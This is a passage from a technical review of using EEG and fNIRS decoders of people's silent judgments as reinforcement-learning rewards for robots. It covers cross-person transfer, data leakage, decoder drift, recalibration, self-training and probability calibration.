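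Decoders trained on one person did well on that person, with an average F1 of 0.79 for two grades and 0.75 for three, but none worked on anyone else. The table gives the F1 scores of decoders trained on several people. Random guessing would score 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three.

| Condition | Two grades: pooled | Unseen person | Fine-tuned | Three grades: pooled | Unseen person | Fine-tuned |
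|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, steering | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lander, steering | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flappy Bird, steering | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
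| Mean | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The decoders did no better than guessing on people they weren't trained on. Santaniello and colleagues consider only the best result promising, an F1 score of 0.54 for watching the robot. F1 can fall below chance when a decoder gives nearly all of a new person's recordings the same grade, so a score that low doesn't necessarily mean that the decoder had the grades backwards.

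Fine-tuning used about 20 percent of the new person's data. Santaniello and colleagues report in their abstract that it raised average F1 by 17 percent for two grades and 41 percent for three. These are relative gains from a very low base. With two grades, the means in the table rise from 0.49 to 0.55, a gain of 13 percent rather than 17, and end only 0.05 above chance. With three grades, they rise from 0.29 to 0.41, which matches the reported 41 percent within rounding, but more than a third of that gain only brings the decoder up to chance.

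A score of 0.55 is a weak basis for a reward, although weak decoders have still helped robots learn. The gain still shows that a little personal data helps in every condition. The training groups were also small. In a condition with 10 participants, the decoder trains on nine people, which is probably too few to cover the ways people differ.

Santaniello and colleagues also trained models to predict a continuous error score, the distance between the agent's action and those of ten near-optimal policies. Pooled models explained about 80 percent of the variation in this score, but they failed on unseen people. Fine-tuning on 30 percent of a new person's data produced a usable result only for steering the lander, where the share of variation explained rose from 1 percent to 23 percent.

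### Overlapping windows and data leakage

The gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar people might be smaller than it looks, because the scores on familiar people may be too high. Santaniello and colleagues cut each recording into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, starting every 1 or 2 seconds. With six-second windows and one-second steps, each window shares five seconds with the next. They used 60 percent of the windows for training and 20 percent each for testing and validation, but they do not say whether they kept neighboring windows, or windows from the same episode, in the same set.

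If the researchers split the windows at random, most test windows would have had a near-copy in the training data. Both immediate neighbors of a test window would fall outside the training set only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so 84 percent of test windows would have at least one neighbor in it. The researchers also dropped some windows to balance the grades, which would lower this figure. Neighboring windows nearly always have the same grade, because the agent keeps playing badly once it has started. A decoder could therefore score well by copying the grade of the most similar training window, without learning anything about how the brain responds to poor play.

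This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training data. Leaving gaps between windows would not fully prevent it here, because the researchers filtered out all changes faster than one cycle every five seconds. The remaining signal changes so slowly that even windows a few seconds apart would look alike.

The scores are mixed evidence on whether this happened. The within-person decoders did almost as well with three grades as with two, as they would if they were copying, since a near-copy reveals the grade however many grades there are. But a random split would have helped the pooled decoders in the same way, and their scores dropped from 0.66 to 0.45 when the third grade was added. The researchers released their recordings, so anyone can settle this by retraining the decoders with whole episodes held out.

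This problem doesn't affect the leave-one-subject-out scores, because the test person contributes nothing to training, but it could affect the fine-tuned scores. If the 20 percent of windows used for fine-tuning came from random points in the recording, about nine in ten of the remaining windows would overlap at least one of them, again before any balancing. Part of the small gain from fine-tuning could then come from leakage too.

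A related kind of leakage comes from people's identities. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) examined decoders that diagnose disease from short segments of EEG. One experiment used two-second segments from 98 patients at a memory clinic, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. The segments did not overlap, but each patient's segments were more similar to one another than to anyone else's. When segments from one patient appeared in both the training and the test data, a decoder could identify the patient and output the diagnosis it had learned for that patient.

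Their other experiment is closer to the feedback problem, because each patient contributed equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure data, so recognizing the patient did not reveal the class. In both experiments, splitting the data by segment greatly overstated how well the decoder would do on new patients. Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 papers that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG and found that most had split their data by segment.

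How much accuracy a decoder loses on unseen people depends on the model. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a study of 121 children, decoders built on hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers split the data by child instead of by segment. A small neural network still classified 72.7 percent correctly on unseen children. But *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* points out that no advance in model design can correct a split that puts the same people in both the training and test sets.

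If a chain will serve only one person, it is reasonable to train and test its decoder on that person. The test should use a later episode or day than the training data, because that is when the decoder will have to work.

### Error signals transfer better

The fNIRS results are close to the worst case. ErrPs are more likely to transfer to new people, because they occur a fraction of a second after a definite event and have roughly the same shape in most people.

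The largest public test of this dates from 2015, when the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest on EEG from people using a brain-controlled speller. The speller displayed the letter it had inferred, and contestants had to predict from the EEG whether the letter was right. They had labeled recordings from 16 people and had to make predictions for 10 others.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) included the same recordings in a comparison of 55 models on 57 tasks. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50 percent. The best score was 68.7 percent on unseen people and 69.9 percent within subjects. Both are slightly inflated because they are the highest of dozens of scores. Individual models also varied a good deal between the two tests. EEGNet, a small neural network from 2018, scored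 56.3 percent within subjects and 66.2 percent on unseen people. The gap of about one point between the best scores therefore means little, but there is no sign of the collapse seen with fNIRS.

That collapse does occur with other EEG signals. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the decoder had to tell whether a person was listening to a voice on the left or the right. One network scored 67.7 percent within subjects and 49.1 percent on unseen people, which is no better than guessing.

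In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training a decoder on a lot of data from other people with training it on a little data from the person tested. One task was to detect the P300, a positive peak that appears about 300 milliseconds after something a person has been waiting for, such as a flash of the letter they want to spell. EEGNet reached a balanced accuracy of 78.4 percent when it trained only on other people's data and 69.0 percent when it trained on a tenth of one session from the person tested. The result was the reverse for motor imagery, in which people imagine moving a hand or a foot. EEGNet scored 63.4 percent with other people's data and 72.1 percent with a small sample of the person's own.

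A likely explanation is that people respond to an expected flash in much the same way but differ in how they imagine movements. Like the P300, ErrPs are brief responses to an event, so other people's data may be a better starting point than a short calibration session for a chain that uses ErrPs.

Two further studies support this. *A Plug&Play P300 BCI Using Information Geometry* replaced each person's own average P300 with one from other people and found no significant difference in performance across 23 people. One participant did better with a decoder calibrated entirely on other people than with one calibrated on their own recordings. The researchers say this usually happens when a person's own calibration data are poor. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) used a generic ErrP decoder, one with no personal calibration, in real time with people who had spinal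 cord injuries. It also cites earlier work in which a generic decoder performed about as well as a personalized one.

Emotion decoders can also do well on people they were not trained on. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports leave-one-subject-out accuracy of 88.7 percent for three classes of emotion in one session of a well-known dataset. But if the held-out person watched the same film clips as everyone else, a decoder can score well by recognizing responses to features of a particular clip, such as its brightness or noise, instead of the emotion.

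Some signals may contain too little information for decoders to transfer to new people at all. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) tested how well 13 decoders could identify which of five vowels a person had heard. Their average accuracy on people they were not trained on ranged from 19.4 to 21.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

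### Pretraining and calibration

Several groups hope to solve the problem with EEG foundation models, which are trained on large collections of mostly unlabeled recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. The *EEG Foundation Challenge* (2025) still treated transfer as an open problem. It asked for models that could decode new people and new tasks without further training, and noted that most existing decoders had been trained on a few people doing a single task.

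Pretraining does help. Chen and colleagues varied the pretraining data for one model design from 600 to 30,000 hours. Average performance on unseen people rose by 4.2 percentage points, a modest gain for fifty times as much data. Within-subject performance rose by 6.7 points, so the gap between the two did not close. Larger models were not consistently better.

Pretraining also helped least where labels were scarce. Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with identical ones that started from random settings. Pretraining improved performance by an average of 8.2 points with all of the labeled training data, but by only 0.4 points with 2 percent of it. This makes it less likely that a pretrained model will need just a few labels from each new user.

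Several benchmarks have compared retraining a whole pretrained model for a new task with leaving it unchanged and training only a small final layer. Liu and colleagues found that full retraining was significantly better for 9 of 12 models. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most pretrained models beat two ordinary networks when fully retrained, but only five still beat the stronger of the two when left unchanged. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025), whose conclusions about transfer between people are more optimistic, shows that the better choice can be hard to predict. On a four-way motor imagery task, one model's score fell from 47.7 percent with full retraining to 32.3 percent when left unchanged, while another's rose from 25.8 to 47.9 percent.

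According to *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026), pretrained models win on large clinical datasets, but well-tuned ordinary networks can match or beat them on small ones, and feedback datasets are small. In *NeurDuo-EEG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Kaggle recordings and found that a simple linear decoder, with an AUC of 0.623, beat all six earlier pretrained models, including one that had used those recordings in its pretraining. Only their own new model did better than the linear decoder.

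The more dependable remedy is to train on other people and then calibrate briefly. *Enabling Rapid Calibration of BCI Systems that Detect Movement-Related Cortical Potentials* (2026) tested this with children who have cerebral palsy, using brain activity related to movement. It reports accuracy above 90 percent with little or no calibration during the session. An earlier study of such children found about 75 percent accuracy with same-day calibration, but only 40 to 53 percent with a decoder trained on other people. That study used a different task, so calibration may not account for all of the difference.

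Calibration needs labels, and *Online and Offline Domain Adaptation for Reducing BCI Calibration Effort* (2017) describes two ways to get them. In offline calibration, a person might watch a football match with the cap on, mark a few highlights afterwards, and let the decoder find the rest. In online calibration, the person presses a button whenever they notice a target, until the decoder can take over. The same methods would work for feedback on a robot, as long as the person can press a button or the researchers can stage obvious mistakes. Matters of taste have no obvious mistakes to stage, so the person has to give some explicit opinions first.

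### Whose judgments reach the reward

Average accuracy hides large differences between people. In the emotion study, accuracy exceeded 98 percent for one of the 15 participants and was much lower for two others. Some of this spread is luck, since individual scores in the vowel study ranged from 11 to 29 percent even though the decoders could decode almost nothing. But differences as large as those in the emotion study matter when a reward combines several people's reactions.

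Suppose several people watch the same behavior, and each detected error adds a penalty. Let $d_i$ be 1 if person $i$ disapproves of the behavior and 0 if not. Let $s_i$ and $c_i$ be the decoder's sensitivity and specificity for that person, measured against what the person actually thinks. The probability that the decoder reports an error is then

$$P(\text{flag}_i) = (1 - c_i) + (s_i + c_i - 1)\, d_i.$$

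The first term is the false-alarm rate, which applies whatever the person thinks. The person's opinion affects the reward only through the second term, so its weight is

$$w_i = s_i + c_i - 1 = 2b_i - 1,$$

where $b_i$ is the balanced accuracy for that person. Someone whose signal the decoder reads perfectly has a weight of 1. Someone it reads at chance has a weight of 0, and contributes only noise. The maze decoder's average rates of 73 and 70 percent give a weight of 0.43.

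In a hypothetical example, ten people watch a robot hand over tools, sometimes fast and sometimes slowly. Six dislike the fast handovers, and the decoder's balanced accuracy for them is 0.58, which gives each a weight of 0.16. Four dislike the slow ones, and their balanced accuracy of 0.84 gives each a weight of 0.68. Excluding false alarms, which add equally to both, a fast handover receives an average of 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 penalties and a slow one 4 × 0.68 = 2.72. The robot therefore learns fast handovers, although six of the ten people prefer slow ones.

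Nobody chose those weights, and they don't reflect how strongly anyone feels. When everyone agrees, as with wrong turns in a maze, they don't change the direction of the reward, because poor decoding only weakens the signal. If decodability is unrelated to opinion, they don't cause a systematic bias either, although the reward effectively reflects fewer people than took part. They can bias the reward when decodability and opinion are related. The participants with spinal cord injuries in *Feel Your Reach* had weaker ErrPs on average than the controls. If a developer pooled both groups' reactions to train an assistive robot, the people who need the robot could have less influence on it than the controls.

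False alarms can cause a separate bias when people watch different things. If the decoder raises false alarms on 30 percent of good moves for one person and 10 percent for another, the policy will learn to avoid whatever the first person watched.

In principle, a developer can correct for both effects by subtracting each person's false-alarm rate from their rate of flags and dividing the result by $w_i$. This gives everyone an equal say on average, but it magnifies the noise. Estimating the opinion of someone with a weight of 0.16 as precisely as that of someone with a weight of 0.68 takes roughly 18 times as many reactions, because the number needed grows with the square of the ratio of their weights. The correction also requires labeled data from each person to measure $s_i$ and $c_i$, and it fails for anyone whose reactions the decoder decodes no better than chance.

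Those measurements depend on good labels too. If a rule supplies the labels, as in the fNIRS study, a person who disagrees with the rule will look like someone whose brain is hard to decode. Giving that person less weight would discount a dissenting opinion rather than noise.

Researchers sometimes leave out the people who are hardest to decode. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026), a study of brain responses to flickering patterns, reports a mean accuracy of 71.8 percent after excluding one participant whose accuracy was far lower. It also reports the results with that participant included. Readers of a benchmark can compare the two figures, but when decoded judgments are used to train a policy, leaving someone out gives their judgments no weight, and the finished policy contains no record of what they thought.

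## Drift in the decoder during use and training

A decoder calibrated on the person who will use it can still lose accuracy later, because the relation between that person's signal and their judgment changes. Some of this drift happens over time as electrodes move, equipment ages, and people get tired or used to the task. Training adds to this drift because the policy makes fewer and different mistakes as it improves, so the person reacts to behavior that was rare or absent during calibration.

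Bayes' rule separates the two causes. For a signal $x$, the probability that the person noticed an error is

$$P(\text{error} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{error})\, P(\text{error})}{P(x)}.$$

The decoder estimates $P(\text{error} \mid x)$ from its calibration data. Time mostly changes the distribution of signals that accompany a noticed error, $P(x \mid \text{error})$, and of those that accompany correct moves. An improving policy lowers $P(\text{error})$, and it also changes $P(x \mid \text{error})$ if its remaining mistakes are smaller or of a different type.

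### Drift in implanted interfaces

The most detailed measurements of drift come from people with paralysis who have electrodes implanted in the brain. A decoder turns their neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a robot arm. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* lists several causes of drift, including tiny movements of the electrodes against the tissue and neurons that switch between active and inactive states. An electrode can start picking up a different set of signals within days or even hours. According to *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, a 2018 review, implanted movement interfaces often need daily recalibration.

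Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, followed two people who moved a cursor to targets using decoders that stayed fixed throughout. The researchers measured the angle between the decoded direction and the direction of the target.

| | Participant T11 | Participant T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Recurrent neural network | Linear |
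| Sessions | 15 over 142 days | 6 over 28 days |
| Angle error, earlier sessions | 26.8° | 39.6° |
| Angle error, later sessions | 88.4° | 58.8° |

A cursor that moved at random would be off by 90° on average, so T11's decoder had become nearly useless. Its decline was uneven. T11 had good control for about three months, and both participants' control briefly recovered in a session after getting worse (day 93 for T11 and day 28 for T5), so one good session is weak evidence that a decoder still works.

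The signals started to change long before control failed. Many of them were strongest when T11 intended to move in one particular direction, called the signal's preferred direction. In the sessions between days 7 and 93, these preferred directions had shifted by an average of 47° from where they started, and after day 100 the average shift was 62°. The decoder kept working despite the earlier shift, presumably because it combined hundreds of signals.

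Patterns of combined neural activity may last longer than individual signals. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, recorded neural activity in two people as they imagined reaching movements, over 1,106 and 871 days. They reduced each day's activity to a few combined patterns, aligned these between days, and found that they remained stable over several years. A decoder that reads aligned patterns could in principle work for longer than one that depends on particular neurons.

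The FALCON benchmark tests how well decoders cope with such gaps. *NeuroLens* (2026) describes one of its datasets, in which a monkey made finger movements in 13 sessions over 36 days. Decoders train on the first four recording days and are tested on the last four, three of which came three to four weeks after the last training day. *SPINT* (2025) describes another dataset, from a person attempting to control a robot arm, with six days for training and seven for testing. Entrants can use unlabeled data from the later days, a few labeled trials from them, or no data from them at all, so the benchmark can separate a decoder's own robustness from the benefit of recalibration.

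Users of these interfaces can see when the decoder gets their intended movement wrong. If the cursor veers left, they can push harder to the right or pause, and Pun and colleagues suggest that their participants may have done so. Users can also adapt to a decoder. *Tracking single units in chronic, large scale, neural recordings* cites studies in which repeated use of one decoder led to stable brain responses that suited it. But a person silently judging a robot has no way to notice when the decoder mistakes approval for disapproval, so they can't compensate.

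In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) changed the color of a cursor whenever their decoder detected an ErrP. In a feedback chain, a display like this would let people see and report false alarms, but a wrong color change is itself an error and might trigger another ErrP.

### ErrPs over months

EEG has its own sources of drift, including muscle tension, electrical noise, attention, mood and fatigue. But each scalp electrode picks up the summed activity of many neurons, so losing a few has little effect. ErrPs have proved fairly stable.

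Ferrez and Millán (2008), in *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*, had five people press keys to move a cursor left or right toward a target. The program moved the cursor the wrong way 20 percent of the time. A decoder trained on one day's EEG recordings identified 79 percent of errors and 84 percent of correct moves about three months later. Decoders trained and tested on the same day identified more than 82 percent of each, so accuracy changed little over the three months.

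The signal also lasted when people only watched. In *To Err Is Human* (Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, 2007), three people watched a cursor that moved by itself. Seven weeks after calibration, the decoder identified 59 to 74 percent of errors and 84 to 92 percent of correct moves, depending on the person. *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chavarriaga and Millán, 2010) reported stable signals over periods from 50 to more than 600 days. Its decoder's balanced accuracy was about 70 percent, lower than in the key-press experiment.

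Iwane and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Sixteen people steered a cursor with a joystick in three sessions, with an average gap of 46 days before the second and 30 days before the third. In 30 percent of trials, the cursor suddenly veered off at an angle. When the decoder was given the moment of the turn, its balanced accuracy was 87 percent within the first session, 89 percent when the first session's decoder was applied to the second, and 89 percent again in the third. Judging by their reaction times, people also seemed to stay engaged through the ten runs of a session.

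Time alone seems to be a smaller problem for ErrP decoders than for implanted ones, at least in healthy volunteers who repeat the same laboratory task. All of these experiments also set the error rate in advance, whereas a policy in training would change both the error rate and the task. Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues report in *Using frequency-domain features for the generalization of EEG error-related potentials* that the usual ErrP features are stable over time for each user but carry over poorly to other tasks.

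### Drift caused by the policy

Rarer errors may be easier to detect. When Ferrez and Millán repeated their experiment with a 50 percent cursor error rate, the ErrPs had the same shape and timing as at 20 percent but were slightly smaller. A 2014 review by Chavarriaga and colleagues reports a similar result at 40 percent. If the trend continues at lower rates, each remaining error will produce a stronger response as the policy improves. However, a decoder calibrated when errors were common will tend to overestimate the probability of an error once errors are rare.

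Smaller errors have the opposite effect. Iwane and colleagues tested turns of three sizes under two conditions. In one, the decoder was given the time of the turn. In the other, called continuous decoding, it had to detect when the turn happened. The table shows the results from the second session.

| Size of the turn | Detected, moment known | Detected, continuous decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 94% | 72% |
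| 40° | 88% | 60% |
| 20° | 62% | 35% |
| False alarms when there was no turn | 6% | 5% |

Suppose a policy's mistakes are at first as obvious as the 60° turns, and it improves until the only ones left are as subtle as the 20° turns. With continuous decoding, the share of its mistakes that draw a penalty would halve, even though neither the person nor the equipment had changed. The reward would be weakest for the mistakes the policy still had to unlearn.

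A small mistake does not always deserve a small penalty, because the size of a movement is a poor guide to how much it matters. A robot that drifts slightly off course next to a full glass can do more harm than one that takes a wide detour across an empty table. The weaker signal still carries some information about severity, since the ErrPs grew with the size of the turn, both when people steered and when they watched a playback. People also noticed turns of this size. When asked whether the cursor had turned, they began, on average, to answer "maybe" at 8° and "yes" at 12°.

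The policy may also start making different kinds of mistakes. Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez measured what happens to a decoder when the task changes in *Task-dependent signal variations in EEG error-related potentials for brain-computer interfaces*. Ten people watched two simple tasks in sessions a few days apart. In the first, a circle jumped to one of three rectangles, and in the second, a square moved one step at a time along a grid. Both tasks had a marked goal and a 20 percent error rate, and participants only had to judge whether each move was right.

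| Task tested | Errors detected, decoder trained on the same task | Errors detected, decoder trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping circle | 78% | 66% |
| Stepping square | 73% | 51% |

The ErrPs had much the same peaks in both tasks, but at different times. The late negative peak, for instance, came about 500 milliseconds after a jump and 450 milliseconds after a step. Some people's decoders lost a lot of accuracy and others almost none. Moving only the goal within a task lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The tasks fell on different days, so time could explain part of the loss, but Iturrate and colleagues attribute it to the task because earlier studies had found ErrPs stable over months.

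They also found that a decoder could rely on a shortcut that would fail if behavior changed. In the jumping task, people's eyes followed the circle, so when the goal stayed on one side, correct and wrong jumps produced different eye movements. A decoder trained on unfiltered EEG could use these movements, and it detected 83 percent of errors, compared with 78 percent for one trained on filtered EEG. When the goal moved, the unfiltered decoder's detection rate fell by 14 points and the filtered decoder's by less than 6. In a feedback chain, the decoder that performed better at calibration could therefore perform worse once the policy's behavior changed.

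A decoder can also lose accuracy when the person's role changes. In *Error-related Potential Variability*, nine people watched and played two games. Switching from one game or role to another generally lowered balanced accuracy by at least 5 to 8 points compared with a decoder trained on the same condition. When each decoder was tested on its own condition, the one trained on people steering a ball around obstacles did best, but it transferred poorly to the other conditions. A decoder calibrated on people playing a game is therefore likely to lose some accuracy when they watch a policy play it. In the obstacle game, errors also became less frequent as the players improved, much as they would with a learning policy.

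Attention may also fall, which would make the ErrPs smaller. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that ErrPs already tend to be smaller in people who only monitor a device. Watching a policy that hardly ever fails is dull, so observers may be distracted when its few late errors occur. That would work against the gain from rarity, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger over a full training run, because each compares fixed conditions.

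### Supervised recalibration

The most direct remedy is another calibration session, after which the researchers either train a new decoder or adjust the old one.

Iturrate and colleagues compared the two. For each new labeled response $f$ of class $j$ (error or correct), their adaptive decoder moved its stored average for that class slightly toward the new response:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow 0.95\,\mu_j + 0.05\,f.$$

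The updated decoder started out ahead because it already had data from the other task. But a decoder trained only on the new task overtook it after 66 trials in one direction of transfer and 32 in the other. After 300 trials, the new decoder led by 4.2 and 2.9 points, respectively. The updated decoder may have fallen behind because the update changed the averages but kept other parts of the old decoder, such as its estimate of how the signals vary together. Training a new decoder took fewer than 100 trials, or about five minutes of EEG.

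Five minutes was enough because one move in five was wrong, which gave about 20 errors. If the policy now errs on 2 percent of its moves, collecting 20 errors at the same pace would take about 50 minutes. The researchers would have to stage some errors, and these should resemble the policy's current ones, because a decoder recalibrated on blatant mistakes would look accurate but still miss subtle ones.

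Pun and colleagues devised a way to tell when a decoder needs recalibration without using labels. Their method compares the distribution of neural signals in the latest 60 seconds with the distribution in early sessions when control was good. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. When combined with the decoder's outputs, this score correlated with the angle error at 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5.

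The method would need changes before use in a feedback chain, because it uses only the signals, $P(x)$, which also change when the policy makes fewer errors. The score could therefore rise because training was working. Pun and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, since short windows mainly reflected the directions in which the person happened to be moving. One-minute windows averaged this out, but longer windows would not help with a falling error rate, which changes over the whole of training.

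### Alignment without labels

Unsupervised alignment adjusts new signals to look like the old ones, so that the old decoder can go on reading them. The simplest version, which *NeuroLens* uses in one of its settings, rescales each channel by its recent mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

If an amplifier doubles every signal overnight, rescaling each channel to its earlier range removes the change completely. More elaborate methods, such as the one Bashford and colleagues used, match the combined patterns of many channels between the earlier and later periods. All these methods work best when the person is doing much the same thing in both periods, because they treat any difference between the periods as drift.

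Suppose a decoder reduces each response to one score. Scores average 0 for correct moves and 2 for errors, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the decoder flags any score above 1. It detects 84 percent of errors and falsely flags 16 percent of correct moves. At calibration, 20 percent of moves are wrong, so the mean of all scores is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 1.28. If the policy's error rate later falls to 5 percent and nothing else changes, the mean falls to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.09.

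Rescaling corrects for this success as if it were drift. The old threshold lay 0.47 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a score of 0.61 in the new data. The decoder now detects 92 percent of errors but raises false alarms on 27 percent of correct moves. Without rescaling, it would have worked as before.

One way around this would be to show the person the same short clip containing errors in both periods and compute the rescaling from those responses alone. The mix would then be constant, although people might react less to an error they had already seen.

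### Self-training

In self-training, the decoder decodes new signals, the program treats the output as correct labels, and the decoder trains on the signals with those labels. This can repeat indefinitely without anyone having to stop work to label data.

Cursor interfaces can get such labels from the targets users reach. Once the user has reached a target, the program can assume that the earlier movements were meant to go there and relabel them. Pun and colleagues point out that this background recalibration depends on the decoder still working reasonably well. Even so, the target reached adds information missing from the decoder's moment-by-moment output.

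A decoder of silent judgments usually has nothing comparable. Suppose it gives a signal the error probability $q$ and then trains on $q$ as the label. For a new output $p$, the usual loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. The existing decoder already minimizes the loss, so it learns nothing. If the program rounds the outputs to "error" and "correct" first, training makes the decoder more confident in the answers it already gave, including the wrong ones.

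Self-training can still follow a slow drift if it assumes that each class forms a cluster. As long as most labels are right, the average of each cluster moves with the signals. But this method fails when errors are rare. One such case is the decoder from the last example, with 5 percent of moves wrong. After each round, the program averages the flagged and unflagged scores separately and sets the new threshold halfway between the two averages.

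Most of the scores flagged in the first round are false alarms, which are lower on average than scores from real errors. They pull down the flagged average, which lowers the threshold and lets in more false alarms. The false-alarm rate rises from 16 percent to 24 percent after one round and eventually settles at 43 percent. Further rounds then leave the threshold unchanged, so the program would appear to have converged on a stable decoder. If 20 percent of moves were wrong, the rate would instead settle at 27 percent.

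The policy can make a decoder's mistake harder to discover. If the decoder wrongly flags a certain way of gripping a cup, the policy learns to avoid that grip. The person then sees fewer examples of it, so a correct reading has fewer chances to overturn the label.

Breaking the cycle requires information from outside the decoder. For interfaces that decode commands, ErrPs can provide it. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe systems that update the command decoder when the user's brain registers a mistake. An ErrP decoder would need a different check, such as asking the person directly about a small sample of moves.

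### Recalibration during training

Replacing the decoder partway through training also replaces the reward. Suppose the policy loses one point for every flag. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the expected penalty for a route of $n$ moves, $m$ of which the person dislikes, is

$$n(1-c) + m(s + c - 1).$$

False alarms therefore build up over a long route even if the person likes every move.

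A robot can take a 26-move route with no moves the person dislikes, or a 20-move route with two moves the person dislikes. The table compares the decoder from the earlier example before and after the mistaken alignment.

| Decoder | Penalty for the 26-move route | Penalty for the 20-move route | Route the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% sensitivity, 16% false alarms | 4.16 | 4.56 | 26 moves |
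| 92% sensitivity, 27% false alarms | 7.02 | 6.70 | 20 moves |

The person's opinion doesn't change, but after recalibration the policy learns the route they like less, even though the new decoder catches more errors than the old one. A plot of the policy's reward over time would also be misleading, because the reward drops from −4.16 to −7.02 before the robot changes its behavior.

Keeping the decoder fixed avoids the sudden jump. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) does this for stability, though it allows for infrequent updates. But even with a fixed decoder, the same behavior starts to receive different penalties if the person's signals drift.

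Many training methods, including the one Kim and colleagues used, keep past moves and their rewards in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so after recalibration the buffer holds rewards from two decoders. Rescoring the old recordings with the new decoder makes sense if the old decoder was faulty from the start. If the signals drifted instead, the old decoder was the right one for the old recordings, and rescoring them would introduce errors. Testing both decoders on labeled recordings from both periods would show which happened. If each decoder suits its own period, the developer can keep the original rewards and put them on a common scale with the same correction that gives several watchers equal weight.

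## Turning a decoder's probability into a reward

The maze program subtracted the same penalty for every response above its threshold, so it penalized the agent as heavily for a borderline response as for an unmistakable one. Many decoders also output a probability that the person noticed an error, and a reward based on that probability preserves the difference. Two studies of simulated robot arms took this approach, one by Kim and colleagues and the other by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. Their reward formulas differ only by a constant, but in some tasks that constant determines whether a robot ever finishes.

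### Calibration and ranking

A decoder is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the moves to which it gives an error probability of 0.9, nine in ten should be errors. To check this, researchers sort moves into bins by probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of real errors. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of moves in each bin:

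$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|f_m - \bar p_m\right|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of moves in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of moves, $\bar p_m$ is the bin's average probability and $f_m$ is the fraction of the bin's moves that are real errors. The table shows a hypothetical decoder's output for 100 moves.

| Error probability from the decoder | Moves | Real errors | Share of errors | Gap |
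|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. Most of it comes from overconfidence, because when the decoder assigns a 90 percent probability to an error, the error is real only 60 percent of the time.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which the AUC measures. Replacing this decoder's three outputs with 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUC at 0.70, because the order of the moves would not change. A decoder that gave every move a probability of 0.36 would also have an ECE of zero, since 36 of the 100 moves are errors, but its AUC would be 0.5 and an agent could learn nothing from it.

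Two common corrections adjust the log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Temperature scaling divides $z$ by a single number $T$, chosen to fit labeled data that the decoder did not train on. A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability toward 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. Platt scaling replaces $z$ with $az + b$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where the shift $b$ is zero.

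Neither method changes the ranking as long as $a$ is positive, but only Platt scaling can correct a decoder that consistently overstates or understates errors. In the example, temperature scaling would leave the middle group at 0.50 for any $T$. Platt scaling with $a = 0.41$ and $b = -0.49$ gives 0.20, 0.38 and 0.60, close to the true shares.

### How well calibrated EEG decoders are

Neither robot-arm study reports its decoder's calibration. The most detailed measurements come from motor imagery, so they may not apply to ErrPs.

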